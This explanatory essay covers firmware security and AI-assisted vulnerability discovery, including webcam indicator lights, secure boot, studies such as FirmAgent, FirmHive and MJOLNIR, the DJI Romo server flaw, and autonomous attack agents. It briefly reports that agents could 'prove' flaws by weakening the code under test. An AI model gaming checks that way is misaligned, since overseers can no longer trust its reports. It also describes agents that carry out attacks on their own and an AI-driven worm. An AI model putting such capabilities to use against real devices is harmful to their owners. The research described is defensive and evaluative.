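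From 2008, officials at a US school district secretly took more than 30,000 pictures through the webcams of laptops they had given to students. The first sign of the spying was a green light that came on briefly with each picture. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) later showed that software could have recorded on the same MacBook models without turning on the light.

Apple had wired the webcam light to a signal that put the image sensor on standby, so the light normally came on whenever the sensor was active. But the sensor had a setting that made it ignore this signal, and any ordinary program on the computer could replace the camera's firmware and use that setting. Wiring the light to the signal is therefore not enough if firmware can make the sensor ignore it. Thinkst's *Lights Out* (2024) summarises a conference talk demonstrating that malicious software could also turn off the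 webcam light during recording on a few older ThinkPad laptops.

Connecting the camera's indicator light to the sensor's power supply is more reliable, because firmware then can't power the sensor without also turning on the light. Purism's *Controlling the LEDs* describes a laptop that uses this design for its camera and microphones and also has a switch that physically disconnects them.

Apple's *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* states that its laptop cameras can't activate without the light turning on. In an online discussion started by varenc, a commenter who claimed to have been the security architect for this feature said that Apple redesigned it after the 2014 research. The commenter said that a power chip now keeps the light on, without any firmware, whenever the sensor has power and for about three seconds after even a single picture. Other participants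 objected that no outside researcher had confirmed this, and the commenter said they would welcome such a check. The account is detailed and fits Apple's statement, but readers can't verify who wrote it.

Apple's MacBook Neo shows a green dot on the screen, instead of a hardware light, when the camera or microphone is in use. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), the dot is drawn by a system on the chip that is isolated from the main operating system. Even an attacker with full control of macOS should therefore be unable to hide it. The developer Guilherme Rambo considers it almost as secure as a hardware light. Software can evidently control a trustworthy indicator if attackers can't reach that software, but users have to trust that Apple has isolated it properly.

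Even a perfect light shows only that the sensor is on, not who receives the picture, and somebody has to be looking at the light. A cover avoids both problems for a camera. In *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people understand why an opaque cover works and can see that it is in place, and that a remote attacker can't move it. But people forget to put the cover back, and covering a microphone doesn't reliably block sound. Many owners of smart speakers unplug them because they don't trust the mute button. Do and colleagues say this distrust can persist even when the button does prevent recording.

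A reliable indicator light does not protect the firmware. Brocker and Checkoway reprogrammed the MacBook camera to act as a keyboard and type commands into the computer. They therefore recommended that manufacturers also sign firmware updates and use chips that can block unauthorised changes. Twelve years later, Schlarp's webcam still had only a checksum to protect its firmware.

### A lock that stops attackers and owners

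Brocker and Checkoway also opposed giving users a way to turn off the recording light, because malware could use it too. They acknowledged that this makes some theft-recovery software less effective, which takes pictures of whoever is using a stolen laptop and works better if the thief doesn't notice.

The same conflict applies to firmware as a whole. A signature check shows whether the holder of an accepted key approved a file, but not who is installing it or why. If the device accepts only the manufacturer's key, it blocks both a stalker who wants to disable a webcam's light and an owner who wants to remove a reminder from a monitor. Strict secure boot would probably have ruled out Schlarp's plan for the ASUS monitor.

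The lock stays in place after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. It still keeps out some attackers, but it also prevents the owner or a volunteer from fixing new flaws. *You Bought It They Bricked It* argues that ending support and blocking replacement software are separate choices. Legal duties aside, a manufacturer could stop maintaining a product and still let owners install other software.

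Chen and colleagues propose a compromise in which owners choose the parts of the firmware they want, and the device checks that the combination is authorised. In their tests, with a wave of 30,000 customised requests, devices were out of action for about a sixth as long as with an ordinary package manager. Owners could leave out unwanted features but could not install their own code without authorisation. The system also relies on a server, so it would be of little use after the manufacturer shut that server down.

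### Physical switches, owner-installed keys and warnings

Other designs, such as Google's Chromebooks, let owners run any software they like but make it difficult for attackers to use the same route. Chromium's design document says the laptops must be secure for ordinary users and open to developers, and acknowledges that these goals conflict. It also argues that openness helps security, because developers with no approved way to install their own systems would probably look for holes in secure boot.

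A Chromebook normally runs only software signed by Google. To change this, someone has to be physically at the laptop to turn on developer mode, either with a hidden switch or through a keyboard procedure protected by a special circuit, so an attacker on the internet can't do it. The design then requires a five-minute delay while the laptop erases the user's data, so that an attacker can't make the change during a coffee break without leaving a trace. The laptop warns at every start that it isn't running Google's system and offers to restore it. Chromium's current user guide, *Developer mode*, still describes this option, though the administrator of a school's or company's laptops can block it.

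Developer mode also weakens the protection that secure boot gives the owner. In the original design, the laptop no longer verifies who signed the operating system and relies on checksums and the file's structure instead. An attacker who gains full control remotely can therefore make lasting changes. The owner couldn't detect them from the warning, which appears at every start anyway.

Owner-installed keys avoid much of this problem. The Android Open Source Project's *Device state* describes how they work on Google's Pixel phones. The owner unlocks the phone, adds their own public key and locks it again. Unlocking and locking each erase the phone's data. Secure boot still works, but the phone now starts systems signed with either the manufacturer's key or the owner's, and rejects all others. The owner has to keep the private key safe, since anyone who steals it could sign software for that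 phone.

Under Android's guidelines, adding an owner's key should require physical confirmation, and only the end user should be able to do it, not the factory or a shop. Each time the phone starts, it shows a warning with a short code derived from the owner's key. An owner who has noted the code can tell if it changes. Android lets manufacturers leave out support for owner-installed keys.

Critics of such designs can object that a buyer might receive a used laptop with spyware already installed. Chromium's document relies on the startup warning to reveal this and advises shops to start returned laptops before reselling them. According to the document, a new user may not understand the warning, and the laptop continues starting after 30 seconds if nobody responds, so that people can use it as an unattended media server. The buyer of a used Android phone can lock it again, which erases the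 data. If no warning then appears, the buyer can be fairly confident that the phone runs the manufacturer's software. Neither design protects against a seller who has replaced the chips.

Theft is harder to deal with, because erasing the data protects the owner's files but leaves the thief with a working device. Erasing it may also remove tracking software that could have helped the owner recover the device. Chromium's document explicitly excludes theft from its scope. A manufacturer could require the owner's password before unlocking, but then someone who bought the device second-hand or inherited it might be unable to unlock it.

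Coercion is a problem because a physical switch shows that somebody is present, not that they own the device or are acting freely. An abusive partner may have hours alone with a laptop, so a five-minute delay makes little difference. The erased data and the warning would make a secret change easier to notice, but they would not help someone whose partner forces them to unlock the device and leave it unlocked. A lock that only the manufacturer can open offers more protection in that situation, at least against altered firmware.

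These designs are also harder to apply to simple household devices, such as webcams and lamps, that have no screen to show a warning. A coloured light could show when the device is running the owner's software, but the manufacturer would have to add protected hardware to a cheap product so that the replaceable firmware could not turn the light off.

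## How well AI finds firmware vulnerabilities

A flaw elsewhere in the code can let someone bypass a signature check, as with Schlarp's lamp, so a device's security depends partly on how easy its remaining flaws are to find.

A search for flaws can report some that don't exist, which someone then has to rule out, or miss some that do. Researchers can measure false alarms by checking each report. Missed flaws are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real product, so researchers often test how many known flaws a system finds.

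### Forescout's study of network software

In November 2026 Forescout, which sells security products for connected devices, published a study that gives the cost of a search as well as its results. Its researchers used AI to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over a network. Many manufacturers use a ready-made stack instead of writing their own, so one flaw can end up in medical equipment, industrial controllers and network equipment from different companies.

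*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the system first used ordinary code scanners to flag patterns that could indicate a flaw, such as copying more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. AI agents running on Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspicious code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the flaw, and researchers could step in to guide it.

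The automated process produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312, about 32%. Of the 99 confirmed flaws, 66 were new, and just over half of those had a high or critical severity rating. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three of its product lines.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours. Checking which candidates were real took about 80 hours, which was 89% of the total time and roughly 15 minutes per candidate. Some of the checking was machine time, because the system attempted the tests itself.

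Running the models cost $1,200 to $2,300, or roughly $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) gives a much lower figure, $2.58 per finding. This matches the $935 cost of the automated code inspection divided by all 362 initial findings, most of which were duplicates or did not hold up. None of these figures includes wages. At $100 an hour, people's time would have cost $4,000, more than the models, even if they did only half of the validation.

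Some of the software was open source, and some was available only in compiled form, like the firmware in most consumer devices. Sugue reports that compiled code cost about six times as much to analyse and took twice as long, so an average over both kinds probably understates the cost for a closed product. Six times the upper figure would still be only about $140 in model costs per confirmed flaw.

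The system also rediscovered 40% of the previously known flaws in these stacks and missed the rest. A manufacturer that relied on one such search would leave many flaws for others to find, while an attacker may need to find only one flaw.

### The comparison with nine months of manual work

Forescout's headline comparison is 90 hours with AI against about nine months without it. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports the nine months as the researchers' estimate for the same workload. According to Pogorelec, however, the figure comes from manual code analysis during Project Memoria, an earlier Forescout investigation with a different workload. Project Memoria covered 14 stacks, while the new study covered ten, including seven that the researchers had already examined.

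The difference also looks larger than it is because the nine months are calendar time and the 90 hours are working time. One person working full time for nine months puts in about 1,400 hours, which is about 16 times as long as the AI study took. A larger team would have put in more. Converting nine months directly into hours gives a misleading ratio of about 70.

The 90 hours also exclude the time the researchers spent building the system, which included writing scanning rules, setting up environments to run the software, and refining the agents' instructions. They based the 32 scanning rules on records of earlier investigations. Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria*, the final report on the manual project, had already listed 11 mistakes that programmers of these stacks kept making. It called the flaws "almost predictable" and forecast that further searches would turn up many more.

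The AI system was therefore looking for kinds of mistake that people had spent months learning to recognise. A team without those records would probably have needed longer or found less. But Forescout can now use the same rules on other products with little extra effort, so the total saving should grow with each search. Daniel dos Santos, the company's head of research, said that AI "did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers" but greatly shortened their work.

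### FirmAgent: fuzzing plus a language model

Forescout used scanners to decide where the agents should look. *FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing (automated test inputs) instead.

Suppose a router has a web page where the owner can enter a name for the device. The firmware later inserts this name into a command to the operating system. If the firmware doesn't check the name first, an attacker can put a command in the name and the router will run it. This is called command injection. To find such a flaw, an analyst has to know where outside data enters the program and whether it can reach a risky operation unchecked.

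Conventional static tools guess the entry points from keywords in the code. When Ji and colleagues tried the most accurate of these tools on six firmware images, only about 22% of the functions it identified accepted outside data. Fuzzing finds entry points more reliably because it can record data as it arrives. On the same images, it reached about 90% of the entry points but only 25% of the risky operations. In one Netgear device, for example, the risky operation ran only if one of two settings was on, and random inputs were very unlikely to turn either on.

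FirmAgent combines fuzzing with a language model, which can analyze code that fuzzing can't reach because it can't satisfy a condition. It first runs the firmware in an emulator and fuzzes it for an hour to find the entry points. The language model then follows the data through the decompiled code, one function at a time, and a further step checks each alert for common mistakes. Another agent writes an input that should trigger the flaw, so that the researchers can test it.

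Ji and colleagues tested FirmAgent on 14 firmware images from seven manufacturers. They looked for command injection and for buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold.

| Tool | Method | Alerts | Real flaws | Share of alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmTaint | Static analysis | 27 | 10 | 37% |
| HermeScan | Static analysis | 215 | 71 | 33% |
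| Greenhouse | Fuzzing | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Hy-FirmFuzz | Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| FirmAgent | Fuzzing and a language model | 200 | 182 | 91% |

Of the 182 flaws, 140 were new. The best evidence that the flaws are real comes from tests on physical devices. The researchers' test inputs worked unchanged for 167 flaws and with small adjustments for the other 15.

The researchers also replaced the language model with HermeScan's method of following data, while keeping the entry points that fuzzing had found. This version found 71 real flaws, the same number as HermeScan alone, but with fewer false alarms. The better entry points therefore reduced false alarms, while the language model accounted for most of the additional flaws that the full system found.

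All 18 of FirmAgent's false alarms concerned buffer overflows. The model sometimes couldn't determine how much memory was available because the code defined that size outside the function being analyzed. Command injection was easier to assess because it doesn't require reasoning about sizes.

FirmAgent found every flaw that the other tools found, but it may have missed flaws that they missed too. The researchers also chose only firmware they could emulate. FirmPilot, described earlier, got only about half of a large collection of firmware images to answer web requests, so FirmAgent's method would not work on many products without further effort.

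### FirmHive: dividing up a whole firmware image

FirmHive, the system in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, avoids this problem by never running the firmware, but the amount of material makes the analysis difficult. One flaw may involve a setting in one file, a script that reads it and a program that the script starts, and a single agent tends to lose track of the setting by the time it reaches the program.

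FirmHive starts with one agent, which looks at the firmware's folders and creates more agents to examine them. Those agents can create others for individual files and functions. Each has one small task and reports to the agent that created it, and a shared record lets the system connect findings from different files. The agents use conventional tools to search files and take programs apart, and must support each finding with a tool's output or a file's contents. A full search for vulnerabilities typically used about 250 agents per firmware image.

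The researchers tested FirmHive on a firmware collection used in earlier studies and compared it with two established static tools, Mango and SaTC. FirmHive raised 1,802 alerts, Mango 1,109 and SaTC 644. The paper's summary describes FirmHive's alerts as vulnerabilities, but the researchers checked only a sample. Of 200 alerts that FirmHive had classed as genuine, they confirmed 142 and rejected 42, leaving 16 unaccounted for. If the sample's 71% confirmation rate holds for all of FirmHive's alerts, about 1,280 were real.

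FirmHive's lead over Mango is also smaller for the kinds of flaw both tools look for. Mango looks only for command injection, buffer overflows and similar flaws in compiled programs. For these, FirmHive raised 1,206 alerts, 9% more than Mango. The rest of FirmHive's lead came from other kinds of flaw and from scripts and web pages, which Mango doesn't examine. That wider coverage is useful to an owner or manufacturer, but it is weak evidence that language models beat conventional tools at finding the flaws those tools were designed to find.

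The researchers counted a flaw as real if an attacker on the device's network with a valid login could exploit it. Many of the confirmed flaws may therefore be less serious than flaws that can be exploited without a login.

By dividing the work among agents, FirmHive raised 36.8 alerts per firmware image, compared with 1.1 for a single agent with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same tools. FirmHive also took 2.3 hours per image instead of a few minutes and processed about 80 times as much text.

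FirmAgent's 91% and FirmHive's 71% are not directly comparable, because they come from tests on different firmware with different definitions of a real flaw. Running the firmware may still explain part of the gap, since it shows FirmAgent where outside data enters. Both systems used DeepSeek models from 2025, so stronger current models might do better with the same methods.

### Firmware unlike the training data

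Neither FirmAgent nor FirmHive uses a model trained specially for firmware. Other researchers still train detectors on labelled code, as they did before language models. These detectors may work well only on code like their training data, which would be a serious weakness because every manufacturer writes firmware differently.

In *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026) trained vulnerability detection models on four collections of code and evaluated them all on the same firmware code. One collection was their own IoTVulBench, a set of firmware code that three experts had checked. The researchers limited the other collections to the same size so that a larger one would not have an advantage.

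The models' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. If a test contains equal numbers of flawed and sound functions, a detector that classifies 79% of each correctly scores 0.58.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| SARD-Embedded | 0.29 |
| D2A | 0.39 |
| PrimeVul | 0.44 |
| IoTVulBench | 0.58 |
| General collections first, then IoTVulBench | 0.69 |

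Combining five models raised the score to 0.73. A conventional static analyser scored 0.31, and a leading general language model without extra training scored no higher.

Detectors trained on other code clearly did worse on firmware than the one trained on IoTVulBench. But the test code also came from IoTVulBench. The researchers set it aside before training and removed training examples that overlapped with it, which rules out simple copying. The training and test code still share the same kinds of project and the same experts' judgements, however. This gave the detector trained on IoTVulBench an advantage, so its score probably overstates how well it would do on products from an unfamiliar manufacturer.

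The code also came from public GitHub repositories, so it still had its original names and structure. When the researchers changed the names, the detector kept 86% of its performance. Compiling and decompiling firmware removes much more than names, so the detector may do considerably worse on closed devices.

### False alarms and wrongly dismissed flaws

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce a lot of work, because most code is sound. The best detector in the study by Rumman and colleagues missed 21% of flaws when set to flag only 0.5% of sound functions. Suppose a firmware image has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are flawed. The detector would find about 16 of the flaws but also flag about 50 sound functions, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false.

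In Forescout's study, the system and the researchers had to check 213 candidate vulnerabilities that they could not confirm. When an outsider sends unchecked reports to a manufacturer or a volunteer project, the recipient has to do this checking instead, and a report of a real flaw may wait behind many false ones.

Researchers often add a second agent that tries to disprove each finding. FirmAgent's results suggest that checking helps. Without alert checks and a step that cleans up the decompiled code, the tool raised 60 false alarms instead of 18 and found ten fewer real flaws.

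A reviewing agent can also discard real flaws. The FirmHive researchers checked 100 alerts that the system had dismissed as false, and 26 were real. A user who reads only the final list would miss these.

In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a system that analyses root-of-trust firmware, the code that performs a chip's first secure-boot checks. They tested it on 34 known flaws that developers had fixed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents that read the code found 18 of the 34, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of those. Most of the eight never reached the testing stage.

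How strict the review should be depends on who will use the results. A volunteer who maintains a project alone may prefer ten reliable reports to fifty doubtful ones. A manufacturer about to put code permanently into a chip has good reason to check the doubtful ones too.

Root-of-trust firmware may deliberately check the same value twice in a row. This looks like a programmer's mistake, but it protects against an attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply to make it skip an instruction. An agent that doesn't know this may report the second check as redundant, or fail to notice when one is missing. MacDonald and colleagues gave every agent a short description of what the project has to protect and whom it trusts. The maintainers of one program, judging blind, confirmed all 24 findings that their system reported with Gemini 3.8 Flash. For four single agents using the same model, between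 67% and 79% of findings were correct.

### Different results from the same firmware

Language models generate text partly at random, and an agent's early steps affect what it examines later. Two searches of the same firmware can therefore find different flaws.

The FirmHive researchers ran the system ten times on each of ten images and measured how much the alerts overlapped. They divided the number of alerts that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either run. The full vulnerability search scored about 0.76. For example, if two runs each raised 37 alerts, about 32 would appear in both and five would be unique to each. Alerts from the simpler arrangements of agents overlapped much less, with scores of 0.11 and 0.16.

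MacDonald and colleagues got much less consistent results. Over five runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, their system reported 25 different issues, 16 of them in only one run. Even if every run had reported the other nine, the average run would have reported only about 12 issues.

The two measurements differ in ways that favour FirmHive. FirmHive set the model to choose its most likely output each time, which removes much of the randomness. It also compared runs two at a time, whereas rare findings accumulate over five runs. Finally, it looked mainly for data reaching a risky operation, a pattern an agent can search for systematically, while many flaws in root-of-trust firmware depend on who should be allowed to do what.

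Repeating the search finds more flaws, but it also costs more and produces new false alarms. Consistent results aren't necessarily accurate, since a system can make the same mistake every time.

### The Tapo C200 camera

The studies so far tested systems designed for research. In December 2025, the security researcher evilsocket published work on a cheap camera, the TP-Link Tapo C200, that is closer to what one experienced person can do with general AI tools.

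AI models helped find earlier research on the camera and, through a connector to Ghidra, explained what functions did and suggested names for them. The researcher chose which parts of the firmware to examine, decided which oddities were security flaws and tested them on a camera. This resembles the loop described earlier, except that a person directed each turn.

The flaws fell into three classes. The first was mistakes in handling memory, of which there were two, including the crash flaw mentioned earlier. The second was missing authentication. The camera carried out some network-setup functions without requiring a login, so someone could disconnect it from its owner's Wi-Fi or see which networks were nearby. The third was a secret encryption key stored in the firmware, where anyone who unpacked the file could find it.

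TP-Link acknowledged the report but postponed its fix, and evilsocket published the findings 150 days after first contacting the company. Many researchers give manufacturers 90 days before publishing.

It is unclear how much time AI saved, because nobody analysed the same camera without it. The case shows that flaws in a popular product aren't always subtle. The manufacturer could probably have found the missing authentication itself by looking for functions that work without a login.

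### Testing before release

A manufacturer has several advantages over an outsider running the same kind of search. It has the source code, which made the analysis much cheaper and faster in Forescout's study. It can test on working hardware, so it doesn't need an emulator. Its programmers can say whether a strange piece of code is intentional, and it can fix flaws before selling the product.

Finding vulnerabilities matters most in a chip's first boot program, because a flaw there lasts as long as the device. Three open-source root-of-trust projects now use MacDonald and colleagues' system to check proposed changes before accepting them. It examined more than 800 in four months. In separate scans of six programs and hardware designs, it found 64 flaws that the maintainers confirmed as new and relevant to security.

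Many of these flaws would not show up in an ordinary crash test. For example, one of the projects had once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had permission to give them, and this did not cause a crash. To confirm this kind of flaw, an agent has to write a test that checks a security rule. MacDonald and colleagues found that such tests could be misleading, because an agent could "prove" a flaw by weakening the code being tested. Their system therefore accepts a test only if the agent has left the product's own code unchanged.

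The system found 17 of the 34 known flaws with Gemini 4 Argon and ten with the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the best single agent found 12 and seven. Because the system missed half the flaws even with the stronger model, a manufacturer would still need human review and other tests. It would also make sense to search old code again whenever a better model comes out.

A camera company may check its own program thoroughly and still ship a flawed network stack from a supplier. Forescout advises buyers to ask suppliers for a list of a product's software components and for evidence of ongoing security testing. A manufacturer could ask the same of its own component suppliers.

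Server firmware can go for years without adequate checks. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is based. An internal research model helped find the flaw in source code that had been public for years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI found the same flaw independently and that it can be used to bypass secure boot.

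Two companies found the same flaw after 18 years, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. This suggests that once models are good enough to find a flaw, several groups may find it soon after each other, and not all of them will report it. Anthropic helped fix this flaw but expects that the fix could take months to reach the servers in use. Searching for flaws before release would have avoided that delay.

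## From a discovered flaw to an attack

Most flaws never harm anyone. To take over a camera, an attacker also needs a way to reach it, an exploit that works reliably, and a reason to go to the trouble. AI helps with some of these more than others, so making flaws ten times easier to find won't necessarily lead to ten times as many attacks.

### Reach, reliability and gain

Who can exploit a flaw depends on where the device is on the network and what the flaw requires. Anyone who can contact a Tapo C200 over the network can crash it using a flaw that evilsocket found, but a stranger on the internet normally can't contact a camera behind a home router. Other flaws require a valid login.

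A researcher needs an exploit to work only once, on a device they can restart, but an attacker usually needs it to work on many devices with different settings and firmware versions. A failed attempt may also crash the device and alert its owner. Published exploits are often not reliable enough for this. VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells data on exploited flaws, tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025, roughly a fifth of that year's flaws. Many of the AI-generated exploits didn't work or were fake. Attackers had used only about 1% of the year's flaws by the end of December. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the company's researchers, who review such exploits by hand, most often reject one because it contains no exploit code.

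The attacker also needs something to gain. A camera can provide private video, and almost any connected device can serve as a base for attacking others. But attackers already have many flaws to choose from, so a new one is worth the effort only if it offers something the others don't. Attackers had used only three of the 975 flaws covered by Microsoft's September 2026 security update, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. They had used one of the 1,415 covered by October's update. Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) also found, in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with serious effects.

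### USB accessories, home networks and the open internet

How dangerous a flaw is depends partly on how an attacker can reach the device. A USB accessory takes commands only from the computer it is plugged into, so an attacker has to handle the accessory, run a program on that computer, or persuade the user to give a website access to the accessory. Schlarp's webcam had almost no protection against altered firmware, but a stranger would still have needed one of these kinds of access to attack it.

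A device on a home network is easier to reach. The router normally blocks connections that start outside, but a guest, an infected laptop or another hacked device is already inside. Manufacturers often treat the home network as trusted, as Elgato did with the lamp that accepted commands from anyone on the same Wi-Fi. In *Everything I own, owned*, Schlarp reports gaining full control of a commercial Dell display and running code on an Eaton backup power supply, besides the five devices described earlier.

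Anyone can contact a device that is open to the internet, and attackers search for such systems automatically. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of a medical records program that VulnCheck put online in seven countries. Attackers began using five of the program's flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The program isn't firmware, but a router or camera that accepts connections from the internet is exposed in the same way.

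Attackers also try to exploit old flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, shows attempts that decoy systems recorded in the first week of September 2026. One targeted a flaw with a 2018 CVE number in the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls.

Many home devices don't fit neatly into these groups. A robot vacuum may sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections, yet keep a connection open to its manufacturer's server so the owner can control it from elsewhere. Anyone who can misuse that server can reach the vacuum without getting past the router.

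### The DJI Romo vacuum cleaners

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. Azdoufal used Claude Code to reverse engineer the messages between the vacuum and DJI's servers, then built a remote-control app. The app connected using the secret token that identified Azdoufal to the servers as the vacuum's owner, but the servers sent back data from thousands of other people's devices.

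*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (The Verge, 2026) describes how Azdoufal demonstrated this to a journalist. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages, which showed where the vacuums were cleaning and what obstacles they had met. Azdoufal had access to over 10,000 devices, counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. When the journalist supplied the serial number of a colleague's Romo, Azdoufal could see that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and soon had an accurate floor plan of the home.

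The evidence for access to cameras is less direct. DJI had blocked remote control and live video from other people's vacuums before the demonstration, so Azdoufal showed only the video from Azdoufal's own vacuum, without entering its security PIN. Azdoufal said that remote control and live video had both worked in an earlier test with a friend. DJI acknowledged that the fault could in theory have allowed unauthorised access to live video.

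The decisive fault was in the permission check on DJI's server. The server checked whether a login was valid but not which devices it covered, so one owner's login worked for thousands of vacuums. The connection was encrypted, but as DroneXL (2026) explains, encryption protects messages only on their way to and from the server. It doesn't limit what someone with a valid login can read once connected.

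Better firmware protections, such as signed updates and secure boot, would not have prevented this, because each vacuum would still have run the software DJI intended and sent its floor plans to a server that gave them to the wrong person. The fault was also unusually useful to an attacker because it was reachable over the internet, the same method worked on every device, and it gave a view into people's homes.

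DJI said it found a "backend permission validation issue" in an internal review in late January. It installed a first fix on 8 February, but this did not reach all of its servers, and a second followed on 10 February. DJI told The Verge that the problem was solved, but about half an hour later Azdoufal's demonstration showed that it wasn't. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the fault on its own, and said after the fix that other flaws remained.

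DJI later reported in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that two independent researchers had also found the flaw and that it had no evidence of misuse of customers' data. It had earlier told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI promised independent security audits. It also agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

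A server fault can expose every customer at once, but the company can fix it centrally. Romo owners didn't have to install anything, whereas a fault in the vacuum's firmware would have needed an update on each machine. The server remains a single point of failure. In October DJI announced a Local Data Mode for its vacuums, and Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reports that the newer Romo 2 can keep working offline.

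*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the case as a sign that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. This is partly right. Azdoufal was not a security professional and wasn't looking for a flaw, but he was a software engineer who led AI work at a company. Claude Code mainly helped by making it practical to decipher DJI's messages for a weekend project. After that, the servers returned the data without any exploit in the usual sense.

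### VEXAIoT's attacks on practice systems

Azdoufal directed the work and stopped at a demonstration. In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could attack connected devices by themselves. Their system has two agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The first examines the target, looks up known flaws and plans a sequence of attacks. The second carries out each attack and reports the result, and the first then decides whether to continue or try again.

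The targets were two practice systems deliberately filled with flaws for teaching and testing. One, IoTGoat, imitates router firmware. The researchers ran each attack 20 times.

| Practice system | Kinds of attack | Runs | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoTGoat | 10 | 200 | 189 | 94.5% |
| Metasploitable2 | 3 | 60 | 58 | 96.7% |
| Total | 13 | 260 | 247 | 95.0% |

These figures show that agents can repeatedly plan and carry out a series of known attacks without a person choosing each step. This is relevant to real products that still contain old, well-documented flaws.

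The 260 runs repeated 13 attacks on two targets, so they measure consistency more than breadth and don't show that the agents could break into 95% of household devices. Every attack had a flaw to exploit, whereas on a real camera an agent might spend hours looking for a flaw that isn't there. The researchers also gave the system the target's address and access to its network, so it didn't have to find a way to reach the target. Both targets were virtual machines that the researchers could reset, and nobody was defending them.

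The answers may also have been in the model's training data. IoTGoat has been public for years, and one output printed in the paper names it and the kind of flaw the exercise is meant to teach. The model would not have that advantage with an unfamiliar product. However, GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, so a newer one might do better with the same design.

### Firmware implants

An attacker who wants to keep access to a compromised device can install a firmware implant, which can survive a reset of the device or a reinstall of the operating system on the attached computer. Schlarp writes that building such an implant used to require a large investment for each model, so people associated implants with "state actor" operations. AI agents have reduced that investment to a few hours for some accessories.

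An implant in an accessory can also affect the computer. Operating systems generally trust a USB device's description of itself, and Schlarp complains that they do little to stop a microphone from starting to act as a keyboard. Reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove the implant, because the malicious code is in the accessory.

Most attackers may not want firmware implants. Someone who already controls a laptop can steal the owner's passwords immediately with ordinary malware, without the risk of breaking the webcam and being noticed. An implant is more useful for watching a particular person or company for a long time. If AI makes firmware analysis easier, this kind of surveillance could become worthwhile against more people, including a small company's accountant or somebody's former partner as well as diplomats.

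Schlarp's advice to assume that any attached device could contain an implant is therefore sensible for people who have reason to expect a determined attacker, but it doesn't show that implants are common. Their number is hard to estimate because most owners have no easy way to inspect a microphone's firmware, and ordinary antivirus programs mainly check the computer, so the small number of public discoveries is only weak evidence that implants are rare.

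### The argument about self-spreading malware

Schlarp worries most about a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that could analyse the devices it encounters and infect them. Schlarp argues that this has been prevented so far because each device model needed its own reverse engineering and testing the results required the hardware. An AI agent can now do the analysis, and malware on an infected computer already has access to any connected devices.

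Schlarp's project partly supports the first claim. The agent needed only a few hours per device, but Schlarp chose the goals and decided what to pursue. Schlarp also reported running altered firmware on only two of the five devices. Analysis now takes much less time, but it isn't yet fully automatic for every device.

The second claim is weaker. An infected computer provides only one real device to test on, and a mistake may ruin it. Schlarp left the monitor's firmware alone for this reason. An attacker wouldn't have to pay for a ruined monitor, but the failure would end the test and might alert the victim. Some results are also hard to check without a person. Software can confirm that a device accepted an update more easily than it can tell whether a light went out.

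The malware would also need a way to spread. A microphone connected to one computer can't reach the computer next door unless somebody moves it. Devices on a network offer more routes, but the malware would still need a usable flaw in each model.

Another objection is that a home may contain a dozen different models, and analysing each one takes time and computing power. An attacker who wants many devices would probably do better to study one popular router in advance than to analyse whatever is in each house. This objection is strongest for rare devices, because an attacker can reuse the analysis of a common model on many victims.

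An attacker also needs a capable model. The companies that run the strongest models can refuse requests and close accounts. In the VEXAIoT tests, seven of the 13 failures happened because the model declined to help. But attackers depend less on these companies than they did, because they can download open models and run them themselves. Harper (2026), in *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers*, reports a proof of concept in which a worm driven by an open model on a single graphics processor adapted its attacks as it spread across networks.

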